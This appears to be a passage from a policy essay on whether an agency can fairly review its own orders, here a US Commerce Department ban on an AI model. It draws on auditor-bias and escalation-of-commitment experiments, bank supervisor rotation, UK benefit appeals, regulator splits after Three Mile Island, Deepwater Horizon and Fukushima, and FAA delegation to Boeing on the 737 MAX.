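Back-checks are easier to transfer to a government department, but they need something definite to check. The colleges could expose a false report because the board had set a numerical limit and they could measure the same chimney again. In June a second laboratory could have repeated CAISI's attacks on Fable 5, but without an agreed pass mark it would have struggled to show that "extraordinarily strong" was wrong. Unlike the board, the Commerce Department also had an earlier decision of its own that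 the result could call into question, and a more honest tester doesn't help much if the official who reads the report prefers a different answer.

### Working for one side

Gujarat's auditors must often have known that their reports were false. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) instead studied people who try to be neutral after taking a side. Its first experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later asked to have their answers excluded. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules left room for judgment, such as how much of its membership fees a sports retailer should count as income this year. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time,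 compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor.

The gap is modest, but it appeared even though the client was imaginary and nobody's fee depended on the answer. The auditors also had unusual reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Having auditors work out their own figure before seeing the company's showed no sign of helping. Having a department's testers write down their own view before reading the developer's evidence might not help either, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a small benefit.

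The second experiment added payment for accuracy. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspapers and campus flyers and put them in groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, each advised by an agent. Everyone read the same background report. After advising their side, the agents estimated the company's value, knowing that only the experimenter would see their answer. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of eight professors had given the company. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

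Some agents received a flat fee, some received a share of the result, and some could hope for future business from their client. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates, so even agents with nothing to gain from a biased figure tended to give one. They knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

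A third experiment, with another 112 people, varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met them, while others chatted with them for a few minutes about hobbies and home towns. The gap between the two sides was smaller than before, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and how well agents knew their clients made no significant difference to it. Agents could also bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts'. More than half did, but only a quarter were that close.

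Paying for accuracy therefore left a large bias in place. How much it removed is unknown, because every agent was offered the bonus and there was no one to compare them with. Three dollars is also a weak incentive. In Gujarat, the best-paid auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the worst-paid, and reports there did seem to respond. I suspect the main difference is that the Gujarat auditors knew they were filing false figures, while the agents believed their own estimates. Money can give people a reason to stop lying, but they can't correct for a bias if they don't know how large it is, however well they are paid.

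Moore and colleagues concede that the agents may instead have privately known better and only wanted to stay consistent with their earlier advice. The distinction hardly matters for a government department, because an official who has told the public that a model is dangerous would feel the same pull towards consistency, and the result of the review would be the same whether or not she believed what she had said.

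These experiments test the effect of taking a side. The closest parallel in June is an official such as Kessler, who defended the order before Congress and whose bureau would have a say in any later order. CAISI's testers had less reason to identify with the order if, as Transformer reports, they had little part in it, though they still worked for the secretary who signed it. The experiments also bear on the legal presumption of honesty in *Withrow*, because the agents may all have been honest and their estimates still differed by millions of dollars.

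However, the direction of any bias is harder to predict in a department than in the laboratory, where a seller's agent knows that the seller wants a high price. In late June a tester at Commerce could have thought that Lutnick wanted a firm defence of his order, or that he wanted the dispute over. Loyalty to him could therefore have made the tester's review either stricter or more lenient.

### Responsibility for an earlier decision

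The experiment closest to Lutnick's position is Barry Staw's, from his 1976 article *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers describe and repeat it in *Economics and Business Review* (2021). Participants imagined managing the finances of a company with falling income, which had decided to spend extra on product development in either its consumer division or its industrial division. Half made that choice themselves, and half read that somebody else had made it. They then saw the results for the next five years. For some, the chosen division had recovered and the other was still losing money, and for the rest it was the other way round. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

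Staw found that people gave far more money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves, even though who made the first choice should not affect how the money is divided. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and one explanation is that people use a new decision to justify an old one. If that is right, the result is evidence that a in the earlier model, the harm to an official of looking mistaken, is more than zero.

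The finding has not held up well. Białek and colleagues analysed answers from 365 Polish speakers, a sample about half as large again as Staw's, which puts his at around 240. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing better, and it made no difference who had chosen it. Earlier attempts were mixed as well:

- Singer and Singer (1986) gave people responsibility for a failing choice, as Staw had. Depending on their personality, participants either cut its funding or split the money about evenly.
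- Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation bias*, found little sign of the effect in seven comparisons about advertising and product design.
- Schoorman and colleagues did find it in simulated management decisions in 1994.
- Pedell and colleagues found it in 2017 among German participants but not Chinese ones.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose design the researchers registered in advance, found "partial support" for Staw's result. A large literature reports the effect, and Sleesman and colleagues published a meta-analysis of the causes of escalation in 2012 and a wider review in 2018. But pooling published studies can exaggerate an effect if journals were more likely to publish studies that found it than studies that didn't, so the preregistered result deserves more weight than its cautious wording might suggest.

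The 2021 replication also left out a step from Staw's experiment, in which the people who made the first choice wrote a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues dropped this step because writing about a choice might change how well people remember the facts, which would make the effect of responsibility harder to isolate. An official who signs an export-control letter has also put reasons on paper, and may later defend them to reporters and Congress. The replication's result therefore weakens the claim that responsibility alone makes people cling to a decision, but is weaker evidence about responsibility combined with a written justification.

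Lutnick's position differs from that of Staw's participants in two further ways. By one official's account, he signed the order at Trump's direction, so he may have felt more like the people who inherited someone else's choice. Staw's participants also saw five years of losses, whereas an official who bans a model seldom gets such clear evidence of a mistake. If no attack follows, the ban may have prevented one or there may never have been a danger. CAISI's reported praise for the old safeguards was about as close to such evidence as the department could get, and the department lifted the order rather than holding to it. That is one case, and pressure to reopen could have outweighed any wish to defend the order.

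### Handing the decision to someone else

If responsibility does make people cling to a decision, the obvious remedy is to give the next decision to someone else, as Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross recommended. Most of the evidence behind this advice came from students in controlled settings, so Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested it in a working organisation and found "conditional support" for it. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested it again in two experiments in 2022. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, in the replication record kept by the open-science group FORRT, lists their outcome as mixed. This is thin support for a reform as expensive as a second agency, though perhaps enough for a smaller change, such as having an official who did not sign the order decide whether to lift it.

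A department might instead keep the same official and hold her to account for how she decides, but the evidence for that is no better. According to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried in 2021 to reproduce an earlier finding that accountability reduces escalation. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could but did not get the original effects, so they ran a second experiment that made participants even more accountable. FORRT records the replication as a failure.

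An official's past mistakes may also affect later decisions. In a 2026 article, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester report two experiments with innovation managers, who decide which new products a company should keep developing. They find that having stuck with a failing project affects later escalation differently from having dropped a promising one too early. A department that once left a dangerous model on sale might likewise judge the next repair differently from one that once banned a harmless model. Handing the decision to another official would not remove that influence if everyone in the department remembers the mistake.

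### From the laboratory to a department

None of these studies covers an agency lifting its own order. Gujarat's auditors were private firms competing for customers, and most of the laboratory evidence comes from students, members of the public and company staff. Career officials have more secure jobs, and they usually decide in groups, with lawyers and superiors reviewing their work. A group might keep one person's pride from affecting the decision, or it might find a mistake harder to admit because more people are responsible for it.

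Laboratory participants also face different pressures than a department does. They decide within minutes and never hear from the company again. Staw's task has nothing like the complaints that build up during a suspension, so his result, even if perfectly reliable, would describe only one of the two pressures on a department.

A closer test would be to give officials from one agency a file on a repaired product and tell half of them that their own office had ordered the suspension. Some files would show that the repair had worked, and others that the product had been safe all along. If officials resist lifting the order only when the file shows the product was always safe, they are protecting their earlier judgment. If they are equally strict with both kinds of file, they may just be cautious, and a second agency staffed from the same profession would probably be as slow.

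## Comparisons between agencies that combine roles and agencies that split them

Nobody has randomly assigned real agencies to combine or split the two roles. The nearest substitute comes from American banking, where two supervisors took turns examining the same banks. A second comparison comes from British disability benefits, where a department reviews its own decisions before an independent tribunal does. Governments have also split several regulators after disasters, but the results are harder to interpret.

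### Two supervisors for the same bank

A US bank can get its charter (its licence to operate) from the federal government or a state. If federal supervisors give worse ratings than state ones, that might be because weaker banks hold federal charters, or because banks expecting trouble have chosen the gentler supervisor. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork. It has state and federal supervisors take turns examining most state-chartered banks, every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 for smaller ones. The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member, and otherwise from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

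Federal and state examiners took turns on a fixed schedule, so banks in the rotation could not choose their examiner, and federal examiners were no more likely than state ones to arrive when a bank was in trouble. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore compare the same bank under two supervisors who applied the same rules. Their data cover examinations from 1996 to 2010. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5, which affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches.

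If federal and state examiners had judged alike, each would have made about half of the downgrades and half of the upgrades. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 45% of the upgrades. They also made 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, which signals serious concern. Most examinations did not change the rating, so the difference for a typical bank was modest. After a first federal examination, downgrades outnumbered upgrades by about 7 per 100 banks. At the state examination that followed, upgrades outnumbered downgrades by about 5 per 100, so state examiners reversed much of the federal change. The gap was widest in the score for management, which depends most on the examiner's judgment.

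Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower returns under federal supervision, but their lending grew at the same rate. Some banks began adjusting their figures in the six months before federal examiners arrived, which probably makes the measured gap in ratings smaller than the true one.

The rotation shows that the same bank's rating depends on who supervises it, but not which rating is right. Other evidence suggests that the state examiners were too lenient. The gap was wider in states where more banks failed, and a bank whose federal ratings had been much worse than its state ratings was more likely to end up in severe distress. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap raised that likelihood by 40%. This evidence is weaker than the finding about ratings, because no rule assigned lenient supervisors to some states and strict ones to others. Agarwal and colleagues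 also concede that the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero, since banks have to take some risks.

Corruption does not seem to explain the leniency. If examiners were going easy on banks in the hope of a job, those in lenient states should have moved into finance more often, but they did so less often. Local unemployment was the strongest predictor of leniency. When unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50% wider, presumably because state officials worried about losing jobs and lending. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were less lenient. An honest official can therefore give a skewed verdict because she is also responsible for something else, such as the local economy.

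Both supervisors examined banks and ordered corrections, so the study compares two bodies with different loyalties rather than comparing combined roles with separate ones. Before the rotation began, both supervisors oversaw these banks in every period. Once they took turns, the stricter supervisor saw each bank only half as often. The banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar banks outside the scheme, and the banks reported fewer bad loans. Adding a second reviewer increases safety if a product has to satisfy both, but can reduce it if the second sometimes replaces a stricter one.

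Disagreement between supervisors can also cause delay. In 2008, Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, became the largest bank failure in US history. A congressional investigation blamed much of the damage on late corrective action, which it traced to inconsistent oversight by the FDIC and the bank's main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision.

### Reconsideration by a department and appeal to a tribunal

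In England and Wales, the Department for Work and Pensions decides who receives Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for people with long-term illness or disability. A claimant who disagrees with a decision must ask the department to reconsider before appealing to an independent tribunal. A developer who thinks an order against its model was wrong from the start is in a similar position.

The figures below come from DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). They cover decisions that followed an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025, and what had happened to them by March 2026. An award review is a check on someone who already receives the benefit.

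| | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Claimant asked for reconsideration | 20% | 12% |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Completed reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals the department conceded before a hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Heard cases the tribunal decided for the claimant | 65% | 80% |
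| All decisions overturned at a hearing | 3% | 1% |

More recent figures are similar. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that 67% of claimants whose cases reached a hearing between April and June 2026 won. UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in November that tribunals had overturned 3% of initial decisions made between April 2021 and March 2026.

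The department and the tribunal review different cases, so comparing 16% with 65% doesn't measure how reluctant each is to correct a mistake. About a third of claimants appeal after reconsideration, and these are probably those with the strongest cases or the best advice. The department then concedes some appeals, presumably the ones it expects to lose, which leaves cases that are harder for claimants to win. Reconsideration should also have corrected the most obvious errors before cases reach the tribunal. Some of these effects raise the tribunal's rate and others lower it, and the statistics don't measure how large each one is.

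The minister's 3% is no better as a measure of the department's accuracy. It counts every decision, including those that gave claimants everything they asked for, and it counts the department as right whenever a claimant gave up.

Comparing the number of changed decisions instead of the rates avoids part of the problem. For initial decisions, reconsideration changed roughly 110,000 awards. Tribunal hearings then overturned about as many, and the department conceded nearly 50,000 more after claimants appealed. More changes therefore came after reconsideration than during it. This is true whatever the merits of the cases that claimants dropped, so the choice of who appeals cannot explain it.

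New evidence could explain some of the later changes, because a tribunal can question the claimant in person. Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2024) reproduces the department's analysis of why it lost appeals. In the first nine months of 2023, the main reason was spoken evidence in 37% of overturned decisions and new documents in 1%. In 56%, up from 14% in 2014, the tribunal reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts. These figures are approximate because the department records one reason per case, but they suggest that most reversals came from a different reading of the same file.

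A different reading does not prove that the department was defending itself. Tribunal panels include a doctor and a member with experience of disability as well as a judge, and they may apply the criteria more generously than a neutral official would. The department's concessions are stronger evidence, because it conceded 45% of appeals over award reviews, all of which had already been through reconsideration. Some claimants probably sent new evidence with their appeal, but officials may also have checked a file more carefully because an outsider was about to read it.

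The department has also changed its own decisions more often without changing who reviews them. In 2019 its staff began contacting claimants to collect missing evidence during reconsideration. Over that year, the share of all reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% to 39%. It has since fallen to 26% in the quarter ending April 2026. Scotland has replaced the benefit with its own. The Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review Decision making for Adult Disability Payment* (2026) examines why Scottish claimants ask for a review less often but have their decision changed more often. Both governments review their own decisions first, so the difference must come from who asks for a review or how officials carry it out.

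Independent review is slow in this system. Social security appeals that ended between April and June 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average, while the department's median time for reconsidering a new claim was 43 days in April. The June ban on Fable 5 lasted eighteen days. If lifting it had required an appeal at the British tribunal's average pace, the model would have stayed offline until the following spring.

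### Three regulators that governments split

Governments often respond to a disaster by splitting the agency that failed to prevent it. Comparisons of the periods before and after such a split are weaker evidence than the bank rotation, because the disaster also changes laws, budgets and public opinion.

Starting in 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed civilian nuclear power. In 1961 it put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but critics still doubted that one commission could do both jobs. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspection, and another agency took over research and development.

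The regulator inherited much of its staff and many of its rules from the old commission. In 1979, four years after the regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that the regulator was preoccupied with licensing plants, and that some of the old commission's habit of promoting nuclear power had survived the split. It recommended replacing the regulator's five commissioners with a single administrator. The accident does not prove that the split was useless, since the old commission might have done worse. Later improvements in safety don't show that the split worked, because regulators and companies made sweeping changes in response to the accident. The pace of licensing doesn't show the split's effect either, because utilities stopped ordering reactors in the mid-1970s as growth in electricity demand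 slowed.

The second case is the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar decided to break up the agency because its missions conflicted (*Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, The Regulatory Review, 2011). One new office collected revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement handled safety.

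The department also introduced stricter rules for well design and hired more inspectors, and oil companies built equipment to cap a runaway well. Any of these changes could have made drilling safer without a split. Some problems also remained after the split. In 2016, GAO found that a restructuring of the safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

Accidents on this scale are also too rare for a before-and-after comparison to show much about whether splitting an agency prevents them. Suppose one happens every 30 years on average and splitting the agency halves the risk. The chance of going 15 years without one would be 78% with the split and 61% without it, so 15 years without an accident would be only weak evidence that the split worked.

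The government has now reversed part of the reform. In April 2026, the Interior Department announced that it would merge the leasing and safety bureaus (Oil & Gas Journal, *Interior Department to merge offshore oil and gas regulatory agencies*, 2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order in July (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). According to the oil industry journal JPT, the department said the merger would improve coordination and efficiency without reducing existing protections. Senior Democrats asked GAO to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight (Office of Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). The merger allows a second before-and-after comparison, but the rarity of accidents will limit that comparison too.

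In Japan, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima meltdowns of March 2011, parliamentary investigators called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. In September 2012 the government replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry. The authority issued tougher standards in 2013 and applied them to existing plants. The first reactor to restart under those standards did so in August 2015.

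The apparently dramatic change in strictness may not be due only to separating the roles. An unreformed agency would also have faced a frightened public after the meltdowns. Courts and local governors kept some reactors closed, and parliament gave the new authority legal powers that its predecessor lacked.

Before the accident, Japan also had a second reviewer, the Nuclear Safety Commission, which sat outside the economy ministry and checked the agency's reviews of new reactors. But in its 1990 guidelines, the commission told plant designers that they did not need to plan for a long loss of electrical power, the failure that destroyed the reactors at Fukushima. The agency shared this assumption, so the commission's checks could not catch the agency's mistake.

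### Carrigan's evidence on regulators with several missions

Commentators blamed regulators' competing missions for the financial crisis, the Gulf oil spill and Fukushima. Christopher Carrigan, who also co-wrote the essay on Stigler discussed earlier, examines the case for these splits in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). He tests the commentators' explanation with statistics, a detailed history of the offshore agency and a formal model.

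For the statistics, he used scores that the White House budget office gave to federal programmes under President George W. Bush. Regulators that also had other work scored lower on average than agencies that only regulated. This gives the critics some support, but the scores reflect how well officials thought a programme set goals and managed itself, not whether it prevented accidents. Congress also doesn't combine jobs at random. If it tends to combine jobs that are hard to separate, the agencies that do them would score badly even if combining the jobs did no harm.

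Carrigan argues that a lower average score does not justify splitting every such agency. Some missions depend on each other, and officials in different bodies may coordinate them badly. For example, the choice of which parts of the seabed to lease affects how dangerous the wells will be, so leasing staff need to know what safety staff know. Separation helps when the missions conflict and depend little on each other, but it can make both worse when the work overlaps.

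Combined roles may not explain the failure of the Minerals Management Service, which was usually blamed on the agency's unwillingness to slow down oil companies that paid it billions of dollars. The revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado, in a different division from the people who oversaw drilling in the Gulf. The two divisions had the same director but otherwise little to do with each other. The agency's best-known scandal, over gifts and parties from oil companies, mostly concerned the Colorado office, which had no part in approving wells.

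Carrigan puts more weight on politics. Presidents and members of Congress from both parties wanted more offshore oil, and the agency went along. *Why Agencies Fail*, an essay on a Middlebury College site, argues similarly that officials who hurried through BP's permit for the Deepwater Horizon site were doing what Gulf-region members of Congress expected. If so, a separate safety bureau would have faced pressure from the same politicians.

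Carrigan's argument is stronger for revenue than for leasing. The same division leased the seabed and policed the drilling, so the people responsible for safety shared managers with people whose job was to get oil out of the ground. Political pressure and combined missions can also reinforce each other, because politicians can more easily ask for less caution when an agency has a production target. A safety bureau with no such target might at least have refused more openly. Carrigan's history therefore shows that combining the roles was not enough to explain the failure, but it may still have contributed.

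Newsday quotes critics of the 2026 merger who say the old agency was too cozy with the industry. The Yellow Book calls this a familiarity threat, and moving inspectors to a new bureau does little to reduce it if they keep visiting the same rigs.

### Promoting an industry and reviewing one's own order

All three reorganisations separated safety regulation from promoting an industry or earning money from it, but none was designed to separate the power to restrict a product from the power to approve its repair. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut and then decide whether it may restart, as it did with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which it ordered shut in 1987. The Japanese authority can do the same, and the American offshore safety bureau could stop unsafe work on a rig and later let it resume.

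An agency that promotes an industry has a reason to be lenient at every stage, from licensing to inspection. An agency that reviews its own restriction may be too strict or too lenient, depending on whether embarrassment or public pressure has more influence. Moving promotion to another department removes the first problem but not the second, because the regulator still has a reason to defend its own restriction.

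The Commerce Department has both problems, because it reviews its own orders and is also responsible for promoting American business. The evidence on promotion applies only to the second problem. The bank study suggests how concern for the economy might soften the department's judgment even without lobbying. Moving CAISI to an independent safety agency would reduce that concern. But if the new agency could both suspend models and clear them for release, it would still be reviewing its own orders, as Commerce did in June.

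When Salazar broke up the Minerals Management Service after the oil spill, he removed one conflict of interest from the agency, but he still had to judge whether the conditions for ending his own drilling ban had been met. His department suspended deepwater drilling in May 2010, the month he decided on the breakup. Companies in the Gulf complained about lost work throughout the suspension. He lifted it in October, before it was due to expire, after the department had issued new safety rules.

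Japan came closest to separating the two roles, though largely by accident. When the new authority opened in 2012, nearly all of the country's reactors were already idle. The authority had neither approved the old safety measures nor closed the plants, so it could judge each proposed restart without having to defend an earlier decision of its own. Most of its first staff, however, came from the old agency. It approved some restarts, and in 2024 it refused one outright because of a possible active fault beneath the reactor. But it has this freedom only once for each plant, because if a reactor it has cleared turns out to be unsafe, it will have to review its own approval.

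## How the US aviation regulator delegates certification to manufacturers

The nuclear and offshore reforms were meant to make regulators more independent of the industries they oversaw. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, does nearly the opposite by letting employees of aircraft manufacturers make many of its safety findings, a practice called delegation. The resulting conflict differs from the one at the Commerce Department, which had its own order to defend, because an employee who certifies for the FAA judges the work of the company that pays her.

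Boeing's 737 MAX airliner shows how delegation can go wrong. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the rest. The FAA then asked specialists from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to examine how it had certified the flight controls. A former head of the US accident investigation board led the team, and none of its FAA members had worked on the MAX. The team published its findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

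### From a design to an aircraft in service

The FAA approves an airliner in two main stages. A type certificate approves the design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches that design and is safe to operate. To earn a type certificate, a manufacturer must show rule by rule that its design complies. The official conclusion that the design meets a particular rule is called a finding of compliance.

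A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended certificate, which takes less work than a new one because the FAA examines only the changed parts and whatever the changes affect. Boeing did this for the MAX, the 12th derivative of the 737 according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The FAA had certified the original 737 in 1967.

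Federal law lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed to issue a certificate to qualified private individuals. For decades it appointed individual engineers and inspectors, called designees. Many of them worked for manufacturers, but the FAA chose each one and supervised them directly. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a unit inside a company. The company selects and manages the unit's members, and the FAA supervises the unit. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009. The new system meant the FAA no longer had to supervise hundreds of people individually, but the people who sign findings on its behalf now report to company managers instead of directly to the FAA.

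### One finding from start to finish

Suppose Boeing has to show that a failure in some piece of flight-control software would not endanger the aircraft. The work divides as follows.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Propose how to show compliance, and who should make the finding | Boeing |
| Decide whether to delegate the finding or retain it | The FAA office that oversees Boeing |
| Run the tests and write the safety analysis | Boeing's engineers |
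| Check the evidence and sign the finding | A member of Boeing's ODA unit if the FAA delegated it, an FAA engineer if not |
| Issue the type certificate | The FAA |
| Pay, rank and promote the unit member | Boeing |

The FAA's main safeguard is the second step, because it can choose to make the important findings itself. To choose well, it has to know which parts of a design are new or dangerous. Authorities in other countries have published criteria for what a manufacturer must show them, typically based on how critical or novel an item is and on past experience. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not determine how anyone decided what to show the FAA's Boeing office.

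Unit members also had trouble raising doubts. They first had to try to settle any question inside the unit. Boeing's guidelines let them contact the FAA directly on technical matters, but only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. An engineer who suspected her managers of hiding something would therefore have had to report the call to the organisation they ran.

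### How MCAS changed during development

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software that tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing first added it because the MAX might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling rules in tight high-speed turns. Flight tests then revealed unacceptable handling near a stall, when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. Boeing therefore extended MCAS to low speeds. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, said this changed MCAS from "a relatively benign system" to "a much more aggressive system".

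MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and one faulty reading could activate MCAS. Both crashes appear to have involved this link between the sensor and MCAS, which the rules for amended certificates made easy to miss. Boeing had kept the sensors from the previous 737, and MCAS didn't alter them, so they counted as neither changed nor affected by a change. The reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed these rules correctly, and recommended extending them to cover parts that affect a change as well as those affected by one.

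Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. Its description of the system was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the older 737. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and the details and some important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files.

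According to Courthouse News, the Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the change, but that Boeing had not told the engineers responsible for certification. The FAA board that assesses pilot training also lacked full information, because MCAS had been removed from the draft manual for flight crews.

Investigators disagreed about how much blame Boeing deserved for this. The inspector general concluded that the company had failed to report "the scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes, as quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). A House committee's final report went further and listed a "culture of concealment" among five causes, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The Joint Authorities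 Technical Review attributed the FAA's ignorance to information reaching disconnected groups in fragments. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the FAA commissioned the technical review, so neither was entirely independent. But they agree that the people deciding what to delegate did not understand MCAS.

### What the FAA gave away

The FAA at first delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing's unit, and delegated more as the project went on. These plans set out how a manufacturer will prove compliance, so Boeing employees were approving the method of proof as well as the results. The reviewers had not examined every company's arrangements, but they had the impression that the FAA rarely delegated this step to other companies.

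The FAA initially kept responsibility for the safety documents for MCAS, then delegated those too. The reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way, to change how the control column felt to the pilot. The reviewers thought that if the FAA's technical staff had understood this, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on it, which might have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose. Nobody can test that judgement, but the reviewers had seen the files and knew what such papers normally cover.

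Two assumptions in Boeing's analysis show what an independent check might have caught and what it might have missed. The first was that a pilot would respond correctly to an unwanted MCAS command within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees by then. A pilot who took eight seconds would have had twice as much movement to correct.

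The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. It allows one second to notice the failure and three to react. The reviewers found no research supporting these figures, and FAA and NASA studies had found that other pilots often took far longer. An FAA engineer who followed this guidance would probably have accepted Boeing's assumption, so a second check would have added nothing.

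The second assumption was unusual, so an independent engineer would have been more likely to question it. The FAA allows a failure it classes as "hazardous" at most once in ten million flight hours. Boeing multiplied the probability of an MCAS failure by one in a thousand, its figure for the chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres at the time. MCAS could then fail once in 10,000 flight hours and still meet the limit. The reviewers said this was not the industry's standard approach, and that the figure came from guidance meant for choosing flight tests.

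### Forty-five people and 1,500

The FAA had limited means of checking the work it delegated to Boeing. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the job. It had to make the findings the FAA had not delegated and also audit the unit's work, so each finding it made itself left less time for supervision.

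A regulator this short of staff may delegate a finding because nobody is free to make it, even if the subject is too dangerous to delegate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers that staff shortages would not determine what it delegates. It did not object to extensive delegation as long as the FAA stayed engaged. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Transportation Committee was harsher and blamed the disaster partly on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

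### Pressure on the people who sign

FAA rules require a unit to work without undue pressure from the rest of the company. Interviews with unit members by the FAA's Boeing office led to a formal finding about undue pressure and an order to correct it. The House committee called the members' position "conflicted representation", because they represented the FAA while working for Boeing.

The FAA also brought two cases over such pressure, and Boeing settled them for $1.21 million, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. One alleged that the company had structured its unit improperly and interfered with its members, and the other concerned pressure during an airworthiness inspection. In 2021 the inspector general found that the programme still did not prevent unit members from having conflicting duties, according to AIN's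 *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

The problem continued after the crashes. In a 2024 report, the inspector general counted 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had passed on to the FAA, according to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). If the unit still had about 1,500 people and each allegation came from a different person, that would be roughly 2% of them. But the count is a poor measure of how common pressure was, because members had to be willing to complain and their complaints reached the FAA through the company they were complaining about. The count could also rise because members had become less afraid to report.

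Complaints also cover only the pressure that people notice. A Boeing engineer might judge her employer's design leniently without any manager asking her to, and underestimate her own bias, as the agents did in the experiments by Moore and colleagues. Nobody would report this, and a fine for interference would not prevent it.

### The 2020 act and the expert panel

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which bars the FAA from delegating findings about safety-critical design features until it has reviewed and verified the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. If this rule had applied to the MAX, FAA staff would have had to look at the four-second assumption, though they would also have needed a reason to doubt their own guidance. The act also raised the penalties for interfering with unit members and required the FAA to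 approve each new member, which restored part of the older designee system.

It also set up an expert panel to examine how manufacturers use their delegated authority. By the time the panel reported in February 2024, Boeing had reorganised its unit to protect members from their managers. The panel thought the new structure was better but still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides who is furloughed first, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024). The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) lists 44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

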